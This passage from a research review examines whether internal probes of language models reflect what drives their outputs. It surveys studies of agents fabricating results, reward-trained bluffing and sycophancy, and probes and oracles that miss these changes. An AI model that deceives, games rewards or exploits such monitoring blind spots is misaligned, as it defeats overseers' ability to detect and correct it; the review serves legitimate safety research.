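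The two lists shared 12 of their top 100 features, and the overlap stayed between 11% and 14% whether the lists had 16 entries or 200. This is far more than the 0.6 shared features in 100 expected by chance, but most of the features that weigh heavily in the probe were not among those the answer was most sensitive to.

Tiwari and colleagues then ablated features by subtracting each fᵢdᵢ from the activation, and counted how often the answer flipped. Removing features that were high on both lists flipped 13% of answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The model always still answered "True" or "False", so the flips did not come from a general breakdown. When they ranked features on one half of the statements and ablated them on the other, the order held but the gap between shared and probe-only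 features shrank. Removing shared features flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for probe-only features and 1.0% for random ones.

Comparing more ways of choosing 16 features complicates the contrast between what the probe reads and what the model uses:

| How the 16 features were chosen | Answers flipped | Relative change in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| By contribution to the probe score, counting how active each feature is | 17.6% | 0.399 |
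| High on both lists | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Largest effect on the answer by gradient | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| At random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Ablating the best-aligned features moved the score more than three times as much as ablating the shared ones but flipped half as many answers. It also removed more of the activation, 13.9% of its length against 5.7%, so the size of the disturbance cannot explain why fewer answers flipped. The set in the top row, which also came from the probe, moved both the score and the answers most, so the failure is specific to rankings that use the probe's weights alone. Ablating the entire probe direction flipped 18.1% of answers, which shows that the model uses some of the information along it.

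The flips did not make the model honest. Its accuracy, already low because it had been instructed to deceive, fell from 40.3% to 33.0%. Over 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. This is partly because the model had answered "True" to 710 statements and "False" to only 90, but 12% of the "True" answers flipped, compared with 4% of the "False" answers. Tiwari and colleagues explain that the shared features supply evidence for answering "True", so removing them pushes the model towards "False" whether or not the statement is true.

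All of this comes from one layer of one model. A side result suggests that the question may not have a definite answer for logistic-regression probes, the most common type. On the same data, these probes reached a training accuracy of at least 98% whatever the penalty on large weights, but the features with the largest weights changed. When the probe with no penalty was compared with the one with the strongest, only 7% of the features in either top 30 were in both. Probes that are almost equally accurate can thus depend on different features, so an ablation showing that the model uses one probe's features may not show the same for another's.

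### When a role moves both the score and the answer

Role-play offers a test closer to ordinary use, because the model says false things without being told to deceive. In *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) use truth probes to test whether a model playing Aristotle only asserts that the Sun goes round the Earth or also represents it as true. A shift in the probe's reading would suggest that the model represents the claim as true, but would not establish that the shift causes the answer.

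Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, added that step. Models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families played a European scholar in the year 1500 and judged claims that people of that time wrongly believed. They called 41% to 89% of these falsehoods true, compared with 3% to 6% without the role. The truth probes' scores shifted in the same direction. An auditor could reasonably have concluded that the role changed what the model took to be true, and that this changed its answers.

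Removing the truth directions reduced the effect of the role by only 0% to 13%. If the role had raised the share of endorsed falsehoods from 5% to 65%, for example, a 13% reduction would still leave it at about 57%. A truth probe at the position where the model produces its answer gave readings that correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but its direction accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. Ghosh reports similar results when the models wrote full sentences, and concludes that the role affects the answer mainly through some other feature at the answer position.

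This pattern fits a common cause. The role changes both the truth reading and, by a largely separate route, the answer, so the two move together although neither has much influence on the other. Ghosh is fairly confident of the effect in these four families but less sure of the mechanism, and tested only linear probes. The models may hold the same information in a form that a linear direction does not capture, and truth could still affect the answer that way. Even then, the direction that the probe reads would play only a minor part in producing the answer.

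### Changes that do not reach the output

An intervention can also fail because its effect disappears on the way to the output. Suppose a researcher adds δ to the activation at layer ℓ. Since each layer adds to the residual stream, the change at the last layer L is

Δh_L = δ + Δu_{ℓ+1} + … + Δu_L,

where Δu_k is the change that the intervention causes in what layer k adds. The original δ stays in the sum, but later layers may respond with additions that offset it. A probe at layer ℓ registers the whole shift. A few layers further on, little of it may remain along the direction that matters, and the answer stays as it was.

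A probe can read information from an activation even when replacing that activation does not change the model's answer. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer to count from one to ten black shapes in an image, which it did without error. The model has a token for each patch of the image and a summary token from which it takes its answer. In the middle layers, a probe could read the count from the summary token with over 90% accuracy. Huang and Chang then used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into the same place in another run, to replace the summary token with the one from an image with a different count. The replacement left the answer unchanged in the middle layers and changed it only in the final layers. They tentatively suggest that attention is still writing information about the count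 into the summary token in the middle layers, so later additions override the replacement.

The shape tokens showed the reverse. In the middle layers, probes read the total count from them poorly, but copying one from a two-shape image into a one-shape image changed the answer from 1 to 2. In the final layers, probes read the count from them with over 90% accuracy, but copying them did not change the answer. A researcher who picked the layer with the best probe accuracy would have picked one where these tokens did not affect the answer. A low probe score also does not prove that a layer is unimportant. The patterns held across 20 pairs of images, though counting shapes on a grid is a much simpler task than deciding whether to lie.

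Persistence matters for language models too. Bajwa and Poesio steered five adjacent layers at once in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct because the causal effect was spread over neighbouring layers. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) studied Ouro-RLTT, which runs its 48 layers four times for each token. Adding a direction to its activations affected the output for about 32 tokens.

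A probe that read only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated any conclusion, could predict whether its eventual answer to a logic question would be correct. The probe's AUROC was 0.758. Kirin then tried seven ways of choosing a direction to push the model towards correct answers, including a probe's weights, the difference between the average activations of successful and unsuccessful answers, and small trained modules. The outputs changed, but none of these methods consistently improved the answers to held-out questions. Kirin trained one of the modules by reinforcement learning. It raised the reward during training but did no better on 12 new tasks than a random direction of the same size.

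Kirin compares the signal to a fuel gauge, whose needle can be moved without filling the tank. Steering may have failed partly because correctness depends on the difficulty of the question, which changing the activations does not reduce. On a second set of questions, the model's confidence in its tokens, combined with simple facts about the question, predicted correctness about as well as the activations did. However, the steering tests were small and used directions from older probes than the one that made the early predictions, so they don't show whether that probe's own direction would have worked.

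These cases explain how an internal score can improve while the output does not. If a researcher steers along the probe's own weights, the new score is

s(h + αw) = s(h) + α|w|².

Shifting the model's activations along the probe's direction raises the probe's score by arithmetic, whether or not the model uses that direction, and even if later layers cancel the change. A higher score at the layer of the intervention therefore shows only that the intervention took place. Evidence of improvement has to come from the model's answers, or at least from a measurement that the intervention does not automatically raise.

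### Interventions that change behaviour

Other experiments have found that truth directions do affect what a model outputs. Marks and Tegmark (2024), in *The Geometry of Truth*, asked Llama-2 models to label statements as true or false after a few worked examples. They then added a truth direction to a small group of activations that earlier tests had shown to matter for the label. Their measure compares the effect of steering with the natural gap between the two classes. Let PD be the probability of the answer "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", averaged over statements. When the aim is to make false statements pass as true,

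NIE = (PD for steered false statements − PD for false statements) / (PD for true statements − PD for false statements).

A normalised indirect effect (NIE) of 0 means that steering had no effect, and 1 means that it made the model treat false statements as it normally treats true ones. If PD is −0.6 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and steering raises the PD for false statements to 0.5, the NIE is 1.1/1.4, or about 0.79. The difference-of-means direction had the strongest effects, including on kinds of statements not used to find it.

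This is close to what Harding's third condition requires, since the changed activation represents a false statement as true and the model labels it true. It is good evidence that these models use a truth direction when they classify statements as true or false. The experiment does not test whether a model will still assert a statement it has labelled false.

Similar evidence exists for properties other than truth. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had a model read stories and rate how happy, sad or frightening the story was after each sentence. Linear probes on the activations predicted these ratings, and steering towards a concept shifted them in ways that the geometry of the activations helped to predict. The probes seem to read the same quantity that steering changes, but the behaviour is again a judgement about a text.

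*Before Agent Tells The Lie* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies behaviour much closer to what safety researchers care about. Its agent, built on Qwen3-14B, worked on tasks it could not properly complete, for instance because a tool was broken or a file did not exist. Nobody told it to deceive. It could report the problem or hide it by guessing or fabricating a result. Li and colleagues marked the first step at which each run's outcome became clear, and used only activations from before that step.

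Their detector is more complex than a linear probe. It averages the activations at every layer over the tokens and steps so far, passes the result through a small trained network, and compares it with stored honest and deceptive runs. On 500 test runs, half of them deceptive, it had an AUROC of 0.894 when given all the steps before the decisive one, and 0.904 when the last seven of those steps were left out. Detectors applied from the start of a run were near chance after one step, at 0.512 on average, and reached 0.800 after ten. So the information the detector uses builds up as the agent works, well before the agent does anything openly deceptive.

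For the intervention, Li and colleagues computed the difference between the average activations of honest and deceptive runs for each type of task, then averaged these differences. They added the resulting direction at every layer, but only in runs that the detector had flagged. Honest outcomes rose from 50.0% to 71.6%, and deceptive ones fell from 50.0% to 27.0%. The remaining 1.4% were invalid.

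The detector flagged 264 runs. Without steering, 216 of these would have been deceptive and 48 honest. With steering, 121 of the 216 became honest, 7 became invalid, and 88 stayed deceptive. Of the 48 honest runs, 35 stayed honest and 13 became deceptive, although the steering pushed them towards honesty. The net gain was therefore 108 honest runs out of 500.

This large effect on unprompted deception is the best evidence in this group of studies that the internal difference between honest and deceptive runs affects behaviour. The evidence would be stronger if Li and colleagues had reported a control using a random direction of the same size. Any disturbance can change the course of a long run, and the 13 honest runs that turned deceptive suggest that this sometimes happened. Disturbance alone would not obviously explain why a larger share of runs moved towards honesty (56%) than away from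 it (27%), but the flagged honest runs are few and may differ from the others in other ways. Li and colleagues' main result also uses the steering strength that produced the most honest outcomes on the test runs themselves, which probably inflates it somewhat.

It is also unclear whether the direction makes the agent more truthful or just quicker to give up. Either change would raise the honesty rate, because the honest course in every task was to report a limitation. Running the steered agent on tasks it can complete would help to distinguish the two, because an agent that gives up too readily would report failures that had not occurred. Li and colleagues call for more targeted interventions that preserve task performance.

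### Directions that detect and directions that steer

The agent study used one method to detect deception and another to steer against it. This is common, because the best direction for detecting a property is often not the best one for changing it. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) had already found that steering along the difference of means moved models towards truthful answers much better than steering along the weights of a logistic-regression probe.

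A small calculation shows why this can happen. Let y be +1 or −1 according to the property, let n be unrelated noise, and suppose that two entries of the activation are a = y + n and b = n. Only a changes with the property, so the difference of means is (2, 0). But a alone is a noisy detector. The best detector is a − b, which equals y exactly, because subtracting b cancels the noise. In general, if both classes vary around their averages with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best linear detector has weights proportional to

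Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻),

and with enough data logistic regression approaches this direction when the classes are also normally distributed. Such weights are useful for reading the property and awkward for writing it. Steering along (1, −1) lowers b, which has nothing to do with the property and which later layers may need for something else.

Bajwa and Poesio compared the two methods on deception, on awareness that a situation has high stakes, and on sycophancy. They scaled every steering direction so that a strength of 1 moved the average activation of examples without the behaviour onto the average of examples with it. Then they asked the model whether a transcript showed the behaviour, steered the model as it processed the transcript, and computed the NIE from its yes-or-no answer.

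For deception and high stakes, the best method for detection differed from the best method for steering, as expected. Logistic regression on the average over tokens detected best on data unlike the training set, with AUROCs of 0.722 for deception and 0.774 for high stakes. The difference of means steered best. At strength 2, it moved the model's judgement of the stakes in real conversations by 1.34 times the natural gap, compared with 0.32 for logistic regression. On one set of deception scenarios, adding more of the logistic regression direction made the model slightly less inclined, rather than more, to call the transcript deceptive.

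Sycophancy reversed the pattern. A difference of means on the last token detected it best, with an AUROC of 0.879, but a logistic probe with learned weights over tokens steered best. The data may explain this, because the sycophantic and candid replies shared a template and differed mainly in their final words. Averaging over all tokens diluted the difference, while the probe with learned weights could give most weight to the word that mattered. Bajwa and Poesio did not steer with the last-token direction that detected sycophancy best, so it is unclear whether the exception reflects anything about sycophancy itself.

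The best layers for detection and steering also differed. High stakes were easiest to detect at layer 20 and sycophancy at layer 19, but steering worked best at layers 6 to 10 for both. Deception was the only case in which the best layer for detection, 12, fell within the best block for steering, layers 11 to 15. Steering at the layer where a probe is most accurate may therefore have no effect simply because that layer is too late in the model.

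"Steering best" here refers to the model's judgement of a transcript, and its own replies often did not change to match. Bajwa and Poesio had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate the steered replies from 1 to 10. In the real conversations where judgements of the stakes moved by 1.34 gaps, the rating of the replies rose only from 1.67 to 2.38. On the two deception sets, it moved by no more than 1.4 points at any steering strength. At one setting for sycophancy, the model became less likely to call a transcript sycophantic, while the sycophancy rating of its own replies rose from about 1 to 9.42, though those replies had also become much less coherent. Each rating is an average over 24 replies, and nobody had checked the judge against human raters, so the small differences mean little. Still, if an intervention changes how a model describes deception, that is weak evidence that it will change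 how often the model deceives.

### What a successful intervention proves

When steering along a direction changes behaviour, and a random direction of the same size does not, the researcher has learned that the direction can move behaviour. It does not follow that differences along this direction explain why the model behaves well in one case and badly in another. Suppose that a tendency to deceive is

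B = 0.1z + u,

where z is the activation's position along the direction, u is everything else, and the two vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. Pushing z up by 20 raises B by 2, twice the standard deviation of u, which would look like a striking success. But the natural variation in z accounts for only 0.01/1.01, or about 1%, of the variation in B. A probe that measured z perfectly would be almost useless for predicting which replies are deceptive.

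The effect of a push should therefore be interpreted together with its strength. On Bajwa and Poesio's scale, a strength of 1 equals the distance between the two natural averages. Many of their largest effects came at a strength of 2, where the activations lie well beyond either average and the text often deteriorates. Ablation doesn't require choosing an arbitrary strength, but it can also take the activation outside its natural range. It shows how much the model's behaviour depends on the information being present, not how much it depends on the information's normal variation.

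A more informative test measures how much of a naturally occurring change in behaviour passes through the direction. The researcher runs the model with and without the cause of the change, such as a role, then resets only the position along the direction to its value without the role and measures how much of the change disappears. Ghosh's experiment is a test of this kind. Its result of 0% to 13% is compatible with the successes of Marks and Tegmark, because a model may use a truth direction to label plain statements but rely on something else when it answers in the role of a scholar from 1500.

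A monitor that only flags replies can work even if the model does not use what the probe reads. In Ghosh's experiment, the probe at the answer position followed the answers closely, and a monitor could use that correlation even though the answers hardly depended on what the probe read. The monitor would, however, rely on the role continuing to shift the score and the answer together. If further training changes how the model reaches its answer but not the truth direction, the score can stay the same while the behaviour changes.

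## When a probe reads the same but the model behaves differently

Several studies have compared probe readings before and after training, or between models trained in different ways. The experiments compared here did not use the probe in training, so the models were not rewarded for producing misleading readings.

### How a reward came to favour bluffing

Bottman and Oblomkov trained their models on puzzles in Datalog, a simple logic language. Each puzzle has facts, rules such as "p3 follows from p1 and p2", and a goal. The model answers DERIVABLE and gives a proof, or answers UNDERIVABLE and lists everything that follows from the facts. A program, the checker, can verify either answer. Each underivable puzzle is a copy of a derivable one with a single symbol changed in one rule, so the two match in facts, number of rules and length. This removes most of the surface cues that spoil harmfulness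 probes.

The puzzles stand in for code review. Tests can reveal bugs but can't prove there are none, so a reward based on tests also rewards the verdict "correct" on any faulty program that passes them. To imitate this, Bottman and Oblomkov gave a reward of b = 0.6 for any claim of DERIVABLE without a valid proof, whether or not the claim was true. They gave 1 for a valid proof. For a refutation, meaning the answer UNDERIVABLE with its list, they gave r if the checker accepted the list and 0 otherwise.

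On an underivable puzzle, the bluff therefore earned 0.6 for certain. The starting model's refutations were valid with probability p = 0.77, so with r = 0.621 an honest attempt earned only 0.48 on average. The training algorithm, GRPO, sampled eight answers to each puzzle and reinforced those that earned more than the group's average. If k of n answers bluff, the expected earnings relative to that average are

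bluff: (n − k)/n × (b − pr), honest attempt: k/n × (pr − b).

With two bluffs among eight answers, a bluff scores 0.09 above the average and an honest attempt 0.03 below it. As long as pr is smaller than b, every group that contains both kinds of answer pushes the model towards bluffing. Honesty was measured as the share of new underivable puzzles that the model called UNDERIVABLE. It started at 99% and, at this setting, fell to 1% or 2% within 40 training steps and then to zero.

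Near the break-even point, the outcome also depends on whether the model gets better at refutations. The checker rewards only valid ones, so training under it raises p. At pr/b = 0.95, four runs under the checker lost much of their honesty and then recovered to between 68% and 85%. Bottman and Oblomkov compared them with four runs under a lottery that rewarded each refutation with probability 0.77, whether or not it was valid. All four lottery runs ended with honesty at 0% or 1%. The two groups started from the same model with the same expected reward but ended up behaving in opposite ways, so they are a good test of what a probe can detect.

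### What the probe registered

Before this training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a logistic-regression probe to the starting model's activations at the last token of the prompt. They chose layer 27, where the probe was 99% accurate. A score above 0 meant "derivable". They then applied this frozen probe to the trained models and fitted a new probe to each.

| Training run | Honesty | Refitted probe, accuracy | Frozen probe, AUROC | Frozen probe, accuracy at old cutoff |
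|---|---|---|---|---|
| pr/b = 3.00, checker | 100% | 99.6% | 1.000 | 99.2% |
| pr/b = 0.95, checker, four runs | 68–85% | 97.5–98.3% | 0.994–0.999 | 91.2–95.0% |
| pr/b = 0.93, checker, one of two runs | 35% | 98.3% | 0.999 | 87.1% |
| pr/b = 0.95, lottery, four runs | 0–1% | 97.5–98.8% | 0.963–0.987 | 56.2–72.5% |
| pr/b = 0.40, checker | 0% | 97.5% | 0.916 | 50.8% |

In the ten collapsed models trained from this starting point, the frozen probe's AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.99, which alone would have given an auditor little reason for concern. But at its old cutoff, it classified 55% to 98% of the underivable puzzles as derivable, as the models themselves now did. Refitting the probe did not help, because it reached 97.5% accuracy both on a model that was 83% honest and on several that were never honest.

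The ranking could survive because the underivable puzzles in the collapsed models crossed the cutoff but still scored well below the derivable ones. Underivable puzzles averaged between −9 and −18 in the models that ended honest. In the collapsed models they averaged between +2 and +13, while derivable puzzles averaged between +22 and +27.

Even the small drop in AUROC can disappear, depending on which layer is probed. At layer 25, the frozen probe's AUROC in the collapsed models was 0.99 or higher. On harder puzzles, where the original probe was only 90% accurate, six collapsed models had AUROCs from 0.895 to 0.953, compared with about 0.97 in the models that stayed honest.

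The distinction may also fade with more training. After 100 steps under the checker, the AUROC was 0.916 at a pay ratio of 0.40, 0.935 at 0.60, and 0.966 and 0.976 in two runs at 0.80. Harsher ratios make a model collapse sooner, so it spends more of those steps in the collapsed state. That would explain the order of the scores, but the evidence is only four runs, and no run from this starting model lasted longer than 160 steps.

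### Separability and position

A made-up example makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose that the scores of underivable and derivable puzzles each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Before training, the two means are −2 and +2. After training, they are +1 and +4. The difference between two random scores, one from each class, has a standard deviation of √2, so

AUROC = Φ((μ_D − μ_U)/√2),

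where μ_D and μ_U are the means for derivable and underivable puzzles, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

| Illustrative example | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score, underivable | −2 | +1 |
| Mean score, derivable | +2 | +4 |
| AUROC | 0.998 | 0.983 |
| Underivable puzzles that score above 0 | 2% | 84% |
| Balanced accuracy, cutoff at 0 | 98% | 58% |
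| Balanced accuracy, cutoff halfway between the means | 98% | 93% |

The AUROC depends only on the gap between the means, which measures how separable the classes are. The share of underivable puzzles above 0 depends on their own mean, which can move a lot while the gap changes little. Moving the cutoff to the new midpoint brings the accuracy back to 93%. Refitting a probe has much the same effect because the new probe adapts to the shift, so its accuracy doesn't reveal that the shift took place.

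An AUROC near 1 can also hardly increase any further. Doubling the gap between the classes from three standard deviations to six raises it only from 0.983 to 0.99999. A change in behaviour that leaves the order of the scores intact does not affect the AUROC. Among the Datalog models, one that was 35% honest and one that was 85% honest both had an AUROC of 0.999.

Position followed the models' behaviour more closely, but it still made them look more honest than they were. For the 35% honest model, accuracy at the old cutoff was 87.1%. If nearly all the mistakes fell on underivable puzzles, the probe still classified about three quarters of those puzzles correctly, twice as many as the model reported. In one lottery run, the probe placed about 45% of underivable puzzles on the correct side of the cutoff, while the model reported 1%. An auditor watching the old cutoff would have noticed a problem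 in every collapsed model, but would sometimes have badly underestimated it. Because a shift can also have harmless causes, an auditor who finds one still needs to test the model's behaviour.

It is unclear what the probe measures in these models. The starting model answered about 99% of puzzles correctly, so the truth and the coming answer almost always agreed in the probe's training data, an overlap that *The Truth Was Never Gone* calls perfect aliasing. The models begin their replies with the verdict, and the probe reads the token just before it, so the score might measure how strongly the model is inclined to answer DERIVABLE. A collapsed model gives that answer to every puzzle, but the inclination could still be weaker on underivable ones. That would produce both a high AUROC and the upward shift, whereas there is no obvious reason for a pure truth signal to shift. Bottman and Oblomkov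 conclude that the collapsed models still represent the truth. The models' activations do still distinguish the two kinds of puzzle, but the probe can't show whether the distinction is a judgement about the puzzle or a remnant of the old tendency to answer honestly.

### Equal accuracy after different safety training

A near-perfect probe score can reveal little about how a model's safety training shaped its behaviour. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) compared the pretrained Llama-3-8B with two versions fine-tuned on 9,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful ones. One version was trained to answer the harmful instructions with fixed refusals, and the other with replies that explained the harm and redirected the user.

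The probes distinguished 300 harmful requests from 300 ordinary instructions, using activations at the last token before the reply. Their accuracy was about 99.7%, or roughly two mistakes in 600, at early, middle and final layers of all three models. The models' replies to 520 harmful requests differed much more. The first behavioural measure below comes from Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier.

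| Version of Llama-3-8B | Probe accuracy | Replies rated unsafe | StrongREJECT score | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | about 99.7% | 92.5% | 0.261 | 43% |
| Trained on fixed refusals | about 99.7% | 44.6% | 0.290 | 61% |
| Trained on explanations | about 99.7% | 35.6% | 0.230 | 68% |

The behavioural measures do not fully agree. Training on fixed refusals halved the share of replies that Llama Guard rated unsafe but slightly raised the StrongREJECT score. One possible reason is that the pretrained model's replies to harmful requests were often too vague or incoherent to be useful, which lowers a StrongREJECT score but does not make a reply safe by Llama Guard's criteria. Both measures rank the model trained on explanations as the safest, but the probe's scores do not show this.

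Zhang and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from their probes. All the harmful requests came from one dataset and all the harmless ones from another, so a probe could score well by recognising the source, topic or phrasing. They conclude only that the differences between these two sets of prompts remain easy to read after safety training, and they do not claim to have found a harm detector that controls the reply. Wang and colleagues' experiments with cleaned and paraphrased prompts show how large the effect of phrasing can be. The Datalog result is stronger on this point because its paired puzzles share nearly all their text. Cross-validated accuracy also does not measure whether the scores of harmful prompts shifted from one model to the next.

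Zhang and colleagues' other experiments suggest why safety training might change a model's replies more than its recognition of harm. They trained a model to answer harmful requests with a fixed refusal and, for comparison, with a fixed, unrelated sentence. The model learned both within about 100 steps and reproduced them almost perfectly on harmful requests it had not seen. At the start of training, the two targets produced updates of similar size in the model's output layer, while varied replies that engaged with the request produced updates about one eighth as large. A fixed refusal therefore seems to be learned much like any other stock phrase. If the model can already tell which requests are harmful, training only has to teach it to answer them with that phrase.

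Further training can also weaken such a link. After training on 7,473 school maths problems, none of which dealt with harmful requests, the refusal rate fell from 60.6% to 16.2% in the model trained on fixed refusals, and from 67.7% to 34.2% in the one trained on explanations. Zhang and colleagues compared probes only on the models before this extra training, so their comparison doesn't show whether the prompts stayed as easy to separate while refusals became rarer.

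### Honesty training that an activation reader missed

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compares internal and external readers before and after training. Its internal reader is an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle is built from Qwen3.6-27B, the model it examines, and reads activations from every layer. It is much more flexible than a linear probe, but the researchers likewise trained it once and then left it unchanged.

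In the sycophancy test, Qwen judged whether the narrators of real-life anecdotes were in the wrong, first neutrally and then after a user had stated the opposite opinion. A case counted as sycophantic if at least four of five answers switched to the user's view. Each reader then had to judge from a single exchange whether Qwen would have reached a different conclusion without the user's opinion.

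The researchers tried two kinds of training. Honesty training fine-tuned the model on general examples of honest answers. Observer training added a separate role, the observer, and taught it to answer questions about the assistant, with correct answers based on the assistant's recorded behaviour. The table gives AUROCs for detecting sycophancy.

| Reader | Original model | After honesty training | After observer training |
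|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself, asked a follow-up question | 0.754 | 0.849 | 0.902 |
| The model itself, shown the transcript as text | 0.608 | 0.752 | 0.838 |
| Another model, GLM-5.3, shown the transcript | 0.697 | 0.785 | 0.799 |
| Activation oracle | 0.638 | 0.639 | 0.829 |

Honesty training made sycophancy easier to detect for every reader that worked from the transcript, but the oracle's score barely changed (0.638 and 0.639). Someone who relied on the oracle would have concluded that honesty training had no effect. The oracle could register a change, since its score rose to 0.829 after observer training. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* interprets this as a sign that observer training changed the model's internal representations in a way that honesty training did not.

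Other explanations remain possible. Honesty training may have changed the activations into a form that the oracle, which was built for the original model, cannot decode. The test sets also differ because each model produced its own transcripts, with 400 for the original, 738 after honesty training and 658 after observer training. Of the 1,721 anecdotes on which the original model had been sycophantic, about 48% no longer gave a clear result after observer training and dropped out of the comparison. The remaining cases may have been easier to classify.

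The figures in the table measure how detectable sycophancy is. A rise in a detector's AUROC after training is not by itself evidence that the model has become more honest, because a model can become easier to catch without behaving better. On a separate test of lies told under pressure from a harmful request, the observer-trained model lied in 0.89% of 4,157 cases, compared with 1.11% for the original, yet most readers became better at detecting such lies.

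Similar training can even make the internal reading worse. When the researchers applied it to the assistant without a separate observer role, the oracle's AUROC for false claims of having run code fell from 0.858 to 0.684. They do not know why, but suggest that learning to describe its own behaviour may have changed how the assistant represents or words such claims.

### Harmful models that describe themselves as safe

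Fine-tuning can also make a model behave differently from how it describes itself. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on six narrow sets of bad examples. Such training often makes a model harmful on unrelated topics too, which is called emergent misalignment. After training on risky financial, medical or sports advice, the models picked the description of a misaligned AI as the one that fitted them in 96% to 100% of trials. After training on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice, they picked the description of an aligned AI every time. But when asked each test question ten times, these last three models gave at least one harmful answer to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions respectively.

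In a preliminary analysis, Weckauff and colleagues found that linear classifiers could detect both harmful behaviour and self-assessment from the activations, and that the two directions were nearly orthogonal in every model. This suggests how a reassuring score could survive harmful training. If training shifts the activations at right angles to a self-assessment probe's weights, the probe's score stays the same however large the shift. However, near-orthogonality is weak evidence that the model handles the two properties independently, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly orthogonal. The self-reports are firmer evidence, since they show self-assessment and harmful behaviour diverging in the models' outputs.

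### Models that stop saying "I don't know"

In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, a study highlighted by Bottman and Oblomkov, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on example answers damages a model's ability to say "I don't know". Probes could still separate answerable from unanswerable questions after the fine-tuning, including probes fitted on the original model and applied unchanged to the fine-tuned one.

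The frozen probes are more informative here, because a refitted probe can be just as accurate when the information has moved to another direction. Bottman and Oblomkov cite Nabi's (2026) finding, in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, that GRPO preserved the accuracy of a refitted probe while its direction rotated. Suppose two classes lie four standard deviations apart, with the same spread in every direction, and training rotates the line between them by 60 degrees. A refitted probe still has an AUROC of 0.998. Along the frozen probe's direction, the gap shrinks to cos 60°, or half, of its original size, and the probe's AUROC drops to 0.921. If a frozen probe keeps working, the old direction must still carry much of the distinction.

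That distinction may not mean the model knows that it doesn't know the answer. Unanswerable questions often ask about the future, matters of taste or impossible situations, and may be recognisable from their wording. A probe could therefore be detecting the type of question, even if the model never uses that information to decide whether to answer.

How often a model says "I don't know" also depends heavily on what its training rewards. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) found that reinforcement learning made models less likely to decline unanswerable maths problems. Adding such problems to the training, with a reward for declining them, restored the models' tendency to decline.

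Bottman and Oblomkov produced the opposite failure by training a small model on school maths problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Its answers were right 70% of the time, so answering and abstaining had the same expected reward at λ = 0.70/0.30, or about 2.3. With a penalty four times as large, the model said "I don't know" to at least 99% of new problems, including every one that it had solved eight times out of eight before training. A model can therefore stop saying "I don't know" when it is true and start saying it when it is false, so how often it says this is a poor guide to what it can work out.

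### Lying, confabulation and different strengths

When a probe gives the right answer and the model gives a wrong one, the model may not be lying. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) studied language models of the time. They compared the probability that a model assigned to an answer when asked with the probability that a probe read from its activations, and described three ways the two can disagree.

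A probe and a model's answer can disagree for different reasons. One reason is deception, in which the model holds information that contradicts its answer. Another is what Liu, Casper and colleagues called confabulation, in which the model has no settled view but answers anyway. Suppose a model gives the true answer a probability of 0.45 and a probe gives it 0.60. With a cutoff of 0.5, the probe is right and the model is wrong, but neither is confident. Liu, Casper and colleagues found that in many cases the probes did better because they were better calibrated on uncertain answers like these, not because a larger share of their answers were confident and correct.

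The probe and the output may also simply do well on different questions, which Liu, Casper and colleagues called heterogeneity. They found that this sometimes happened, and that combining the two methods could improve accuracy. Suppose the model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and the probe 80, with both right on 60. The probe alone is then right on 20 and the model alone on 10. Someone who looks only at the 20 will conclude that the model knew answers it didn't give. The 10 would support the equally odd conclusion that the model gave correct answers it didn't know.

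Neither confabulation nor different strengths explains the Datalog results well. The starting model had solved almost all the puzzles, and the collapsed models gave the same verdict throughout, without apparent hesitation. Their errors fell almost entirely on underivable puzzles, yet refitted probes were accurate on both derivable and underivable puzzles. In one lottery run that had fallen to 1% honesty, the model still attempted 22 refutations in the last ten training steps, and 64% were valid. A valid refutation requires a complete list of what follows from the facts, so the model could still solve at least some of these puzzles. However, the few it attempted may have been easier than average.

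These bluffs might count as lies if a lie is any statement that the model represents as false. If lying also requires an intent to deceive, the evidence is insufficient, because the model could have learned from the reward to begin every reply with DERIVABLE without regard for what a reader would believe. The case for lying is even weaker for models that no longer say "I don't know", because recognising that a question is unanswerable is different from representing one's own answer to it as false. Confabulation describes their behaviour at least as well.

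Editing the model's activations could narrow this down. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), cited by Bottman and Oblomkov, found that such edits can restore a capability that researchers have made a model hide. The equivalent test on a bluffing model would push the scores of underivable puzzles back below 0 and check the whole reply. If the model then answered UNDERIVABLE and gave a valid list, it would have been able to solve the puzzle all along. If only the verdict changed and the lists were wrong, the probe's direction would control the opening word and reveal little about what the model had worked out.

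## Where internal scores do predict behaviour

In other experiments, internal scores and behaviour change together, sometimes closely enough to predict one from the other. How much this proves depends on what the labels recorded, whether the probe was tested on the same model and kind of task it was fitted on, and whether a third factor could have changed both the score and the behaviour.

### Persona vectors and fine-tuning

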